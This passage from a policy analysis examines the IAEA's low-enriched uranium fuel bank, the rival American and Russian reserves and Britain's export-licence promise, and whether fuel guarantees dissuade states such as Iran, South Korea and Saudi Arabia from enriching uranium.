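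The final criteria use the looser phrase "exceptional circumstances", which gives the Director General more discretion. But in the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, Yukiya Amano, the Director General in 2015, spoke of a "non-commercial" disruption. If a supplier stopped deliveries, citing an unpaid bill, and the customer called the bill a pretext for political pressure, the Director General would have to decide who was right or wait for arbitration while the reactor used up its fuel.

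Goldschmidt had more success with his complaint that the draft did not require comprehensive safeguards, which the final version does. He also wanted applicants to have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work, but the Board left out that requirement. Harvey thinks the omission suited both the sceptical states, which refused any duty beyond those they already had under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the bank's supporters, who wanted as many countries as possible to be able to rely on it.

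### What the buyer pays and promises

The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the cylinders leave, so the IAEA can buy replacement LEU without asking its donors for more money. If the price has doubled since 2019, the buyer pays twice as much, so the bank protects a country against being refused fuel but not against high prices. In a worldwide shortage, the agency might wait a long time to find replacement LEU, and the next applicant would find the bank empty or depleted.

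The buyer must also sign a supply agreement that restricts how it uses the material. It may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor, and according to Rauf the LEU must stay at the plant whose supply was disrupted unless the IAEA agrees to another location. The buyer may not use it for nuclear weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose. It needs the agency's consent to enrich the LEU further, send it to another country or reprocess it, which means separating plutonium and uranium from the used fuel. The controls also cover plutonium that forms in the reactor.

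Safeguards, safety standards and physical protection apply throughout, and the buyer is liable for accidents once the LEU leaves the bank. Rauf considers the terms stricter than any national export controls. A country that turns to the bank therefore gets no easier terms than an ordinary customer, but its supplier is an agency with no fuel business of its own.

### Removing the supplier's veto

States that export uranium often keep consent rights, a legal power to approve or forbid later transfers or uses of what they sold. The trade calls the resulting obligations "flags". One batch of LEU can carry several, for instance if one country mined the uranium and another enriched it. Flags help exporters prevent proliferation, but they could defeat the purpose of a reserve. Suppose the bank had bought LEU from a country that kept such a right, and that country later cut off a customer for political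 reasons. Even if the customer met all five criteria and the Director General approved the delivery, the original seller could still block it. Similarly, a developer that keeps the key to an encrypted copy of an AI model can block others from using that copy.

ElBaradei therefore announced in 2009 that the IAEA would buy only from sellers whose conditions did not conflict with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the agency should need their consent before each release. The agency's staff refused, and pointed out that Russia had already allowed the IAEA to pass on LEU from the separate Russian reserve.

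The model supply agreement makes the LEU subject to conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. A supplier might interpret that clause as giving it a veto. Rauf cites a 2012 internal note in which the agency's staff interpreted it to mean that any state that satisfies the Board's criteria can have the LEU. He was close to the dispute and clearly favours the staff's side. An explicit waiver from each supplier would be stronger than the staff's interpretation, which a supplier could contest just when a customer needed fuel.

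Rauf advised buying directly from governments, partly because they could settle the question of consent themselves. The agency instead held an open tender and bought from Orano and Kazatomprom, both largely state-owned.

### Three days of the world's reloads

According to Yudin, supplier and importing states agreed that the bank must not distort the commercial market. A cheap public reserve would take customers from enrichment companies and might discourage them from investing in the plants that importers normally depend on. The bank avoids this by selling only to buyers that cannot get enriched uranium on the market, charging them the replacement cost, and keeping its stock small.

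The stock is very small. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, equates the 90 tonnes with one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or with three reloads. Such a reactor replaces about a third of its fuel at a time. If it refuels once a year, each reload takes about 30 tonnes, and the bank can supply it for

90 tonnes ÷ 30 tonnes a year = 3 years.

A new reactor, which needs a complete core before it can start, would empty the bank at once.

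Jawerth counts about 440 power reactors worldwide in 2021. The bank could thus support one reactor (0.23% of the fleet) for three years, or three reactors (0.7%) for one year. Rauf puts the market's yearly deliveries at more than 380 reloads. The bank's three reloads are less than 0.8% of that, or about three days of deliveries.

BuzzFeed News' *The World's First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals* describes the bank as helping countries with one to five reactors. Five reactors of this size need about 150 tonnes a year, so 90 tonnes would last them seven months. The five criteria also include no rule for dividing the stock if several countries qualify at once. This omission matters much more when a war or a closed trade route hits a whole region than when one importer has quarrelled with its supplier.

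### A reserve without customers

No state is known to have used the bank. In the latest direct statement on the subject, Ulba plant spokespeople said that nobody had requested LEU since the bank reached its full stock in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The material remains available. An IAEA team reviewed the site in September 2025 and was pleased with how the bank was working, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025).

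The bank's supporters expected it to stand idle, and an IAEA memo that Horner quotes describes it as "designed to be used rarely". NTI considers the bank successful if it gives a country the confidence to forgo enrichment and the country then buys all its fuel commercially. The unused bank also costs little to maintain, since the main upkeep is guarding the building and recertifying the cylinders for transport.

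The bank may have gone unused because hardly any country needed it. Robert Einhorn, a non-proliferation expert at the Brookings Institution, told BuzzFeed News in 2017 that its practical effect would probably be limited because the market already had diverse suppliers. The same article named India, Pakistan and Iran as the exceptions to a smoothly working market, but none of them was a likely customer. India and Pakistan lack the comprehensive safeguards that the bank requires, and the IAEA's Board has dealt with disputes over Iran's safeguards record for years. The bank is meant for a country that is in good standing with the inspectors but cannot find a willing seller, and no such country has come forward.

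Both explanations predict an unused reserve, so the absence of withdrawals doesn't show which is right. The supporters are right only if some governments felt safe enough to forgo enrichment and would not have done so without the bank. Einhorn doubted that the bank would have swayed Iran, since a government that wants the option of building a nuclear weapon can always say it needs its own enrichment for energy security.

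## Fuel reserves held by supplier states

A customer that has lost its uranium supplier can turn to reserves kept by the United States and Russia, as well as to the IAEA's bank. Each is larger than the IAEA's, and both were open by 2011, eight years before the bank's last cylinder of uranium reached Kazakhstan. A government that already owns uranium can set up a reserve without donors or a host country. But unlike the IAEA, it has reactors to fuel at home, companies that sell fuel abroad, and disputes with other governments. Catherine Ashton, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, pointed to this difference when the agency's Board approved the bank in December 2010. She called the bank the first assurance scheme "under direct control of the IAEA", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. Britain instead proposed a promise to let fuel exports go ahead,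 without a uranium reserve.

| Arrangement | Who owns the uranium | Who can refuse | What opens it | Could the owner use it at home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | The IAEA | The Director General; the Board, through an open safeguards issue | Exceptional circumstances and no other seller | No, it has no reactors |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | The US government | The energy secretary, the State Department and the export regulator | Any disruption the market cannot fix | Yes, US reactors already qualify |
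| Angarsk reserve | Russia, until delivery | As for the IAEA bank; in practice, Russia too | A disruption with no technical or commercial cause | Yes, after a year's notice |
| British assurance | No reserve exists | The supplier state, on published grounds | Nothing; the promise accompanies a contract | There is no stock to divert |

### America's surplus weapons uranium

In 2005 Samuel Bodman, the US energy secretary, set aside 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that the weapons programme no longer needed. Diluting it would produce about 290 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, according to the Federal Register notice (2011) that opened the reserve. The Energy Department planned to keep about 230 tonnes, enough for six reloads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and use the rest to pay for the processing. For six years no customer could apply because the government had not specified a procedure,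 according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States announces details of the American Assured Fuel Supply* (2011).

Bodman had offered the uranium to foreign countries with good non-proliferation records. Before anyone could take up the offer, Congress asked the Department of Energy to extend it to US buyers. Congress made the request when it funded the IAEA's bank in the 2008 budget, reasoning that this contribution freed the American uranium for other uses.

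A foreign utility must apply for fuel from the American reserve through an American supplier, which has to show that the market cannot replace the lost fuel. A utility that buys only from Russia would therefore first have to find an American supplier. A committee of Energy Department officials reviews the request and the secretary decides. If the uranium is going abroad, the State Department must agree, the Energy Department must consult the Commerce and Defense departments, and the exporter needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some sales also require a finding that they will not harm American uranium companies. The Energy Department promises an answer within a "reasonable time period" but sets no deadline, and it may rank competing requests and weigh other government interests.

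The buyer pays a price based on market indices. The money goes to the US Treasury, so, unlike at the IAEA's bank, a sale does not automatically refill the reserve.

*The American Assured Fuel Supply Program*, from the Department of Energy, estimated at most one applicant a year and said the reserve would help curb the spread of enrichment plants. The department's *Agency Information Collection Extension* (2024), which proposed keeping the application form for another three years, raised the estimate to ten applicants a year but did not mention any sales.

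The reserve's purpose has since shifted further towards domestic supply. The Nuclear Fuel Security Act of 2023, as codified, requires the energy secretary to merge the reserve with a separate federal uranium reserve and to stock it only with American uranium, or with an ally's where domestic production is impracticable. The secretary consults US nuclear companies about how much the country needs to withstand a disruption. Foreign buyers remain eligible, on terms the secretary considers reasonable.

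Domestic demand could absorb the whole stock. The 96 large American reactors use about 2,000 tonnes of LEU a year, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. At that rate, 230 tonnes would last about six weeks. Developers of advanced reactors also want fuel with higher enrichment, in larger amounts than the department expects to have, and factories can make that fuel from ordinary LEU. The 2023 act requires the secretary to consider using stockpiles intended for other purposes if the government can replace the uranium in time.

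In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian uranium but allowed waivers for American buyers with no viable alternative. The Department of Energy (2024) announced that it would not count the reserve as an alternative, which kept the reserve for emergencies but let in more Russian uranium. This was the department's own interpretation, so a later secretary could drop it.

### Russia's duty to issue the permits

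Russia told the IAEA in June 2007 that it would set uranium aside at Angarsk in Siberia, and it had filled the reserve by November 2010. The reserve holds 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, worth roughly $250 million when Russia and the IAEA signed their agreement in March 2010, according to the agency. At least a third is enriched to the highest level that most power reactors use. By the measure the IAEA applies to its own fuel bank, 120 tonnes is enough to refuel a reactor four times. Russia pays for storage, security and inspections.

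Anton Khlopkov, a Russian nuclear policy analyst, describes the release procedure in a chapter of Yudin. The applicant must meet safeguards conditions much like the bank's and must have lost its supply for a reason that is neither technical nor commercial. The Director General accepts the claim if the evidence appears at first to support it and no clear information contradicts it. As with the bank, he needs no vote from the Board, nor does he need Moscow's approval. Khlopkov considers this a key element of the guarantee because the Board may include the states that cut the applicant off.

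Once the Director General sends a notification, Russia must deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. Ownership passes to the IAEA there, then immediately to the buyer, who pays the market price. The agreement, which Yudin reprints, also requires Russia to issue all the export licences and permits in good time. Without that clause, Russia could have made the uranium available but still blocked its export.

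Nobody can enforce the clause. The uranium belongs to Russia and stays on Russian soil until it reaches the port. The two sides settle disputes by consultation, with no arbitrator, and either can leave the agreement with a year's notice. The IAEA said in 2010 that the proceeds of a sale would pay to refill the store, but the agreement only obliges the parties to discuss refilling it. IAEA inspectors monitor the store, so they would probably notice if Russia emptied it, but they could not prevent it.

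The Russian reserve is safer than the American one in one respect, because Russia has much less reason to use the uranium at home. GAO cites an estimate that one Russian company has 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, whereas the United States imported about 81% of its enriched uranium in 2024.

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's head, still put the stock at 120 tonnes when he visited Russia in 2015. No one is known to have withdrawn any of it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a buyer might struggle to find a shipping company, an insurer and a bank willing to handle the delivery.

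### Britain's promise of an export licence

Britain reasoned that a customer with a sound contract mostly needs governments not to interfere. Its proposal, first called "enrichment bonds", went to the IAEA's Board in March 2011. According to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011), 26 members voted for it and eight abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. The Board's approval did not bind any supplier. Each supplier state would still have to sign an agreement with the buyer and the IAEA.

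The model agreement appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011). The supplier's government promises not to "prevent, or otherwise impede or interrupt" deliveries under a particular contract and attaches the export licence to the agreement. The government may revoke the licence only if its international obligations or published export standards require it to. The buyer must have a clean safeguards record, and the licence is suspended while the Director General cannot confirm one.

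A promise to stop supply only under a published standard places almost no burden on a government, and it rules out some abuses. The government could not stop a shipment arbitrarily or add new demands mid-contract. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 came in a confidential letter to one company. A government bound by such a promise would have found it hard to defend that letter as a published standard.

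The exceptions are still wide. The model text does not fix the standards at signing, so a government could apparently publish stricter ones later and then invoke them. The promise lasts at most three years. If the supplier state suspends the licence on permitted grounds, it may also demand the return of uranium already delivered and any nuclear material the buyer has made from it, so the buyer could lose a private stock built up from those deliveries.

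### Who should judge, and what the buyer should pay

Laura Holgate, then a vice president of NTI, discussed the main choices in designing a fuel reserve in a 2006 speech to IAEA members. She was planning the reserve that became the IAEA's bank, but her criteria also show where a reserve held by a supplier state is weak.

Holgate wanted clear conditions set in advance and a judge insulated from politics, such as the Board, the Director General or a panel of arbitrators. She thought some states might insist on pre-approved drawing rights before relying on the reserve. She also argued that the uranium should almost certainly be stored outside the six main supplier countries, and that a growing reserve might be spread over several hosts. Angarsk has an independent judge but is in a supplier country. The American reserve is also in a supplier country, and the officials who apply its conditions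 answer to the government whose foreign policy may have caused the supply disruption.

Holgate proposed that the reserve charge the price in the buyer's broken contract. Suppose a utility has agreed to pay $50 million for a reload and the market price then falls to $40 million. If the reserve sells at the market price, the utility can save $10 million by staging a dispute with its supplier. Holgate's rule removes that incentive. But if the market price rises to $80 million, the reserve receives $50 million for uranium that costs $80 million to replace. Holgate expected that member states might have to pay the $30 million difference.

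The American and Russian reserves both charge market prices, as the IAEA's bank in effect does. This keeps them solvent, but whoever judges a claim must still spot a staged dispute. Market pricing creates another problem when the supplier owns the reserve. A state-owned company could break a $50 million contract, and its government could then sell the same customer a reload from the reserve for $80 million. The customer might recover the difference in court, but only long after it needed the fuel.

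### A buyer in dispute with the owner

Suppose that Russia stops selling fuel to a country because of a political quarrel, and the country applies to the Angarsk reserve. The country meets the trigger exactly. The IAEA Director General checks its safeguards record and notifies Russia, which is then obliged to send uranium to the customer it has just cut off. If Russia delays the licence, the IAEA can ask for consultations, but these could easily continue past the date when the reactor needs its fuel.

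If Russia refused, the other customers of Rosatom, its state nuclear company, would see it break a written agreement with an international agency at a time when Rosatom wants to attract more customers. That might deter Russia in a minor dispute. But in this example, Russia has already accepted damage to its reputation as a supplier by breaking the original contract.

A formal stake in a supplier may do little to secure fuel. In 2010 Ukraine's state fuel company took a 10% share in the enrichment centre at Angarsk, which stores the reserve's uranium but is a separate business. The share came with a guaranteed quantity of enrichment work each year, enough to produce about 8 tonnes of LEU, judging by GAO's figures for American reactors. That would be less than five months' fuel for one average US reactor, and Ukraine had 15 reactors. Russia annexed Crimea less than four years later. Both the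 plant and the uranium were in Russia, and Ukraine could not use its shareholding to compel delivery.

If a buyer were in dispute with the United States, the State Department could withhold its agreement to a sale from the American reserve, and the buyer would have no treaty or contract to cite.

The same reserve looks much more useful after a fire at an enrichment plant or the bankruptcy of a fuel company. The uranium already exists, so these events don't affect it, and the owner has no dispute with the customer and may want to keep its business. The American rules cover such cases if the market cannot, but the Russian rules exclude them, although the uranium would be just as useful. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, defends that kind of exclusion by arguing that the market has always coped with technical and economic failures. If so, a supplier's reserve is most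 useful to a country that another government has cut off. The Angarsk reserve could help a customer refused by the United States, and the American reserve could do the same for one refused by Russia.

### Several rival reserves

A country with access to both the American and Russian reserves may be safer than one with access to only one of them. Suppose each owner would refuse a given applicant in one crisis out of five. If the two decisions are independent, both would refuse in 4% of crises (0.2 × 0.2). Rivalry could lower that figure, since Moscow may welcome a government because it is out of favour in Washington. The reserves are also physically compatible, because both hold uranium hexafluoride made to specifications from the same international standards body.

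The figure rises back towards 20% if the owners tend to refuse the same applicants, which the rules make likely when a country has an unresolved safeguards issue before the IAEA's Board. The Angarsk reserve, the IAEA's bank and the British promise all exclude such a country, and the American reserve requires good non-proliferation credentials. A single accusation, fair or not, could therefore cut a country off from all four. This would be a common-cause failure like the one that threatened buyers of American AI models in June. The three reserves also hold only about 13 reloads in total, or roughly 12 days of worldwide deliveries.

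Britain's scheme offers a way around the shortage of stock. The IAEA's *Nuclear fuel assurance* describes a "stand-by" version, in which the buyer signs a contract in advance with a second supplier, who takes over if the first can't deliver for political reasons. The second supplier's government promises not to interfere. The buyer can then draw on a working enrichment plant rather than a few dozen cylinders, if the plant has spare capacity. The buyer also has to choose the second country carefully. An American stand-by supplier could replace a Russian one, but would be a poor substitute for a British one if Britain and the United States had imposed the same sanctions.

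## Whether a fuel guarantee dissuades states from enriching uranium

Supporters of the nuclear fuel reserves wanted them to discourage countries from building enrichment plants, as well as to supply reactors whose fuel had been cut off. They reasoned that states enrich uranium because they fear a fuel cutoff, and that a credible guarantee would remove that fear. The economic version of this argument, in an analysis from Georgia Tech, is that assured supply weakens the financial incentive to enrich. *Multilateral Nuclear Fuel Supply Guarantees and Spent Fuel Management* (Goldschmidt, 2009) describes similar reasoning behind proposals for jointly run plants.

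The argument leaves out every other reason for wanting a plant. Let C be the extra yearly cost of enriching at home, F the expected yearly loss from a fuel cutoff, and B the yearly worth to the government of whatever else a plant brings, such as exports, prestige or the option of a weapon. The government enriches if

C < F + B.

A guarantee lowers only F. Suppose that C is $100 million and that a guarantee cuts F from $60 million to $10 million. A government that puts B at $70 million will now import instead of enriching, because its total benefit has fallen from $130 million to $80 million, which is less than C. The guarantee changes the decision only if B is between $40 million and $90 million. Outside that range, the government would make the same choice without the guarantee. These numbers are invented, but the evidence suggests that a guarantee would change the decision in few real countries.

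### Importers who needed no persuading

According to Rauf, 30 countries used nuclear power in 2015. Thirteen of them had enrichment plants, six of these on a small scale, and the other 17 depended on others for any enriched uranium they needed. Those 17 already did so before the reserves opened, so the guarantees can't be credited for their restraint, though it shows that importing fuel is a normal choice.

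Most states buy enriched uranium rather than make it, mostly because of price. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, notes that they have found buying cheaper and that it also raises fewer suspicions. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, written before the IAEA approved its bank, calls fuel assurances largely a solution to a problem that most countries do not face. It estimates that countries with direct access to enrichment services generated about 80% of the world's nuclear energy.

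A country that fears a cutoff can store fuel, which is cheaper than building an enrichment plant. If a reload costs $50 million, a utility with one large reactor that refuels yearly could keep two spare reloads for $100 million. At 5% interest, holding this stockpile would cost $5 million a year, plus storage, and would give the utility two years to find a new supplier. The utility knows its own reactor's design, so it can store finished assemblies, which the IAEA's bank cannot offer. A government that pursues enrichment without first stockpiling fuel probably has reasons other than fear of a cutoff.

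An essay for the Century Foundation argues that fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity and is easy to buy or stockpile, so constant talk of guarantees makes it sound scarce and helps governments justify uneconomic enrichment plants. Supporters of guarantees, by contrast, expect that a country that turns down assured fuel will find its enrichment plant harder to justify. Both effects are plausible. Which one prevails probably depends on whether other governments believe the guarantee, since an importer can call a weak promise unreliable.

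Fear of losing fuel supplies has become more reasonable since Russia, the dominant enricher, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks. This is evidence that such fear can push states toward enrichment, but it concerns a shortage across much of the market, and the existing reserves are far too small to relieve a shortage that wide.

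### What the proposals asked of importers

Proposals to put the fuel cycle under international control date back to the first atomic bombs, and they differ most in what recipients would have to give up.

| Proposal | What it offered | What it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch plan, 1946 | An international authority to run all dangerous plants | No national enrichment anywhere |
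| Eisenhower's pool, 1953 | Nuclear material from a common stock | Peaceful use |
| IAEA expert group, 2005 | Options from supply contracts to shared plants | Voluntary participation |
| Six supplier countries, 2006 | Replacement suppliers and reserves | No pursuit of enrichment or reprocessing |
| Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2006 | Leased fuel, with used fuel taken back | At first, no enrichment or reprocessing |
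| German plan, 2006 | A shared plant on land under IAEA administration | No renunciation |
| Angarsk enrichment centre, 2007 | A share in a Russian plant | No development of sensitive technology |
| IAEA bank, 2010 | Fuel of last resort | Safeguards, but no renunciation |

The 1946 plans would have restricted states the most, but the restrictions would have applied to every state. Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the American study, doubted that inspectors could police national plants, so they proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium works, and leave safer research to states. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working.

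President Dwight Eisenhower dropped the demand for international ownership. According to Rauf, Eisenhower's 1953 speech called on states to contribute uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and allot it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Despite qualms, fuel banks hold promise* notes that the aim then was to spread civil nuclear power, and preventing proliferation became the main motive only much later.

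After 2003, giving up enrichment again became a condition of guaranteed fuel supply, but only for importers. In 2004 President George W. Bush called for reliable fuel for states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The IAEA's expert group was more cautious. Its 2005 report (INFCIRC/640) set out five voluntary steps, from stronger market contracts and supply guarantees to regional or wider multinational fuel cycles.

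The following year the United States, France, Russia and three other suppliers offered to arrange substitutes for customers whose supply failed. The Hoover Institution describes this as an attempt to move from decades of discussion to a working mechanism. The offer covered only customers that were not pursuing enrichment or reprocessing. Bush's Global Nuclear Energy Partnership went further and proposed to lease fuel and take it back after use, which would also have relieved customers of their waste. By 2007 the partnership's founding principles stated that participants gave up no rights.

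Shared ownership was meant as a compromise between importing fuel and learning to enrich uranium. Under the German plan, a group of countries would finance a plant on territory that a host state had placed under IAEA administration, and the agency would control exports. Russia did open a shared enrichment centre, at Angarsk. According to the National Academies, it admitted only countries that were not developing sensitive technologies and gave members no access to the Russian machines. Members therefore get fuel and perhaps dividends, but do not learn how to enrich uranium.

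These conditions varied in strictness. Some applied only to a country's present conduct, so a customer that later started to enrich would lose its cover, whereas renunciation binds a country permanently. Holgate described the planned IAEA reserve as one for nations that had chosen foreign fuel and "therefore have no indigenous enrichment facilities", but insisted that nothing in it would limit anyone's rights. The bank's final rules omit even this milder test, so a country with a small enrichment plant could apply if it met the other criteria.

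### Article IV and the price of the bank's approval

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the "inalienable right" of every party to develop peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The article mentions research, production and use, but not enrichment by name. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, read the right as including enrichment. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* rejects that reading.

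Countries without nuclear weapons also had reasons beyond the legal one to object to renouncing enrichment. They had already accepted an unequal bargain in the NPT, giving up the bomb while five states kept it. Georgia Tech observes that without the promise of peaceful technology, the treaty offers them little beyond a vague commitment to disarm. A ban on new enrichment plants would have added a second division, between countries that already had plants and countries that could never build them. It would also have exchanged a permanent right for a promise of fuel that might not be kept. The International Peace Institute (2010) found that the dispute over fuel supply reflected these larger disagreements about the treaty.

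The IAEA's Board therefore approved the bank in 2010 only with members' rights intact, including the right to build or expand their own fuel production. Ta (2012) quotes the agency's principle that these rights "shall not in any way be compromised or diminished". Two years after the vote, Ta still found a widespread belief in the developing world that access to a fuel bank would require giving up enrichment, and a guarantee cannot reassure governments that believe this.

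The concession also left the bank unable to reward states for not enriching. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes fuel banks as a safety net for states that choose not to enrich and denies that they aim to draw states into stricter commitments. The International Panel on Fissile Materials published a plan with a stronger incentive, offering guarantees only to states that did not enrich. IAEA reserves equal to 20 yearly reloads, nearly seven times the present bank, would have backed those guarantees. The Board would have had difficulty approving the plan, for the same reasons the earlier conditions failed.

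### Iran and the foreign fuel that never came

Iran has a well-documented grievance about foreign nuclear supply. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent France $1 billion and acquired an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company with a plant in France, but Iran never received enriched uranium from it. After the 1979 revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tehran's research reactor, and West German builders abandoned the unfinished power station at Bushehr. Russia later took over the Bushehr project, and the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center records that George W. Bush's administration opposed finishing the plant.

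Iranian officials argue from this history, with good reason, that they cannot rely on foreign promises. The revolutionary government had itself cut back the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped paying for part of it, so Iran shares the blame for Eurodif. But joint ownership did not protect Iran after a political rupture, which is a serious problem for the German and Russian schemes.

The grievance could explain why Iran would want a small, open plant making reactor fuel in case of a cutoff, but not why it hid its plant or enriched uranium to such a high level. Iran bought enrichment technology on the black market run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan and kept the plant at Natanz secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. Russia had meanwhile agreed to fuel Bushehr, the country's only power reactor. Since 2021 Iran has enriched some uranium to 60%, far above the level that power reactors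 use.

A guarantee was also least available to Iran, the country with the strongest case for one, because its safeguards disputes kept it from qualifying for the bank. A reserve that cuts off access during such disputes does not reassure a government that expects to have them.

### Profit, status and the weapons option

Iran's conduct suggests motives that no quantity of fuel can satisfy. Carlson (2022) explains that a government can openly acquire the means to make weapons material as part of a civil fuel cycle, whereas earlier programmes usually worked in secret. Specialists call this capability nuclear latency. Carlson adds that a state that enriches uranium may not intend to build a bomb, or may not have decided. It may value having the option, or the attention the option brings.

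Statistical work on nuclear latency has not settled how much each motive matters. Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, catalogues 253 sensitive plants built from 1939 to 2012, coded for military purpose, foreign assistance and possible secrecy. Regressions on yearly data for each country link latent capability to national power, military spending and military personnel. This fits a security motive, but powerful countries also tend to have more reactors and engineers, and none of these variables measures fear of losing fuel. The catalogue ends seven years before the IAEA's bank received its uranium, so it cannot show whether a stocked bank changed any country's plans.

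The commercial motive is easier to check. Macdonald's *More than We Need* found that the world had more enrichment capacity than customers needed and little prospect of a shortage. The study's publisher concluded that Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey had no legitimate economic reason to build plants. That work predates the invasion of Ukraine, and Russian capacity is of little use to a buyer that can't or won't deal with Russia. A large, efficient plant in a friendly country might now find customers, but the commercial case for a small plant serving one or two reactors is much harder to make.

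### South Korea wants parity

South Korea has 26 commercial reactors and exports reactors, but it imports all its nuclear fuel. Under its nuclear agreement with the United States, first concluded in 1974, it needs American approval to enrich uranium. *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (Korea Times, 2026) mentions energy security and the shortage of trusted suppliers, but argues for change mainly on grounds of fairness. Japan enriches without case-by-case approval, and the United States is considering Saudi enrichment even though Saudi Arabia accepts weaker inspections. The article calls for a new agreement as "recognition of Korea's maturity as a responsible nuclear power". Adding fuel to the bank in Kazakhstan would not address this complaint about unequal treatment.

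The existing reserves are too small to help much with the energy argument either. At 30 tonnes per reactor a year, 26 reactors would need up to 780 tonnes, so the IAEA's 90 tonnes would last about six weeks. (The true need is somewhat lower, because a few Korean reactors run on unenriched uranium.)

After President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae Myung on 29 October 2025, the White House announced support for a process leading to South Korean civil enrichment and reprocessing. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, call this a notable departure from past policy. The wider deal included $350 billion of Korean investment, tariff concessions and American backing for nuclear-powered submarines. Lee has rejected building nuclear weapons, but submarines also need enriched fuel, and the IAEA's bank may not supply uranium for any military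 purpose.

Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). Five months later they had effectively stalled, according to *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026). The investment and security commitments are not legally linked, but South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays to the investment projects had held up the security discussions, so enrichment had become part of a trade bargain. American officials can also offer fuel enriched in the United States as an alternative. In October, one of them told reporters in Seoul that the United States had put about $3 billion into enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). Such plants could give South Korea far more fuel than any reserve,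 but would leave it as dependent on Washington as before.

### Saudi Arabia wants to keep its options

Saudi Arabia has no power reactor, so it has no fuel supply to lose. It plans two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each. A 1-gigawatt reactor uses 30 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, so the two would together use about 84 tonnes, and the IAEA's 90 tonnes would last them roughly 13 months. If fear of a cutoff were the main obstacle to forgoing enrichment, Saudi Arabia should be among the easiest countries to reassure.

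Saudi Arabia's energy minister nevertheless announced in 2023 that the kingdom would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", for its own use and for export, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The commercial case is weak. A joint report by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency rated Saudi ore deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine, and Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, saw no near-term reason to enrich uranium in a country without a reactor.

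Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible", and the Saudi foreign minister made a similar remark in 2022. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* argues that Iran's attacks on its neighbours in 2026 will lead many of them to consider a deterrent of their own. This evidence suggests a high value for B, but it doesn't prove that Riyadh has decided to build a weapon, and the Arms Control Association reports no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations.

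Successive American governments spent more than a decade asking Saudi Arabia to forgo enrichment. The agreement the two countries signed in July 2026 drops that demand. It provides for a two-year joint study, after which they may agree in writing to enrich uranium up to 5%, and later up to 20% if a further study supports it. It does not oblige the United States to supply the technology. Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, the Wall Street Journal also reported that the kingdom could pursue its own programme after ten years if the study recommended against the American plant. Two confidential side letters may settle such details.

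AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026, although Trump had said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and recognising Israel. Menton thinks the joint study may simply postpone the decision, since it is hard to see how the study could find a commercial case. Four days after the announcement, the Korea Times was already citing the Saudi terms as a reason to relax South Korea's.

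The United States still demands that Iran not enrich any uranium. Mintz and Sharp see a contradiction in being ready to use force against enrichment in one country while tolerating it in others. They also warn that a 2025 order to negotiate at least 19 more nuclear agreements by the end of 2028 may tempt American negotiators to make concessions on enrichment. Each concession makes it look more as if states that agreed not to enrich were penalized for seeking an agreement too early.

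### Volpe's case for buying states out early

If states want enrichment for status, leverage or security, a better offer would address those motives. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, proposes that the United States "buy out" an ally's interest in enrichment with a package of political, economic and military help designed for that country. The proposal is consistent with much of the criticism of general fuel guarantees, but not with the conclusion that incentives are useless.

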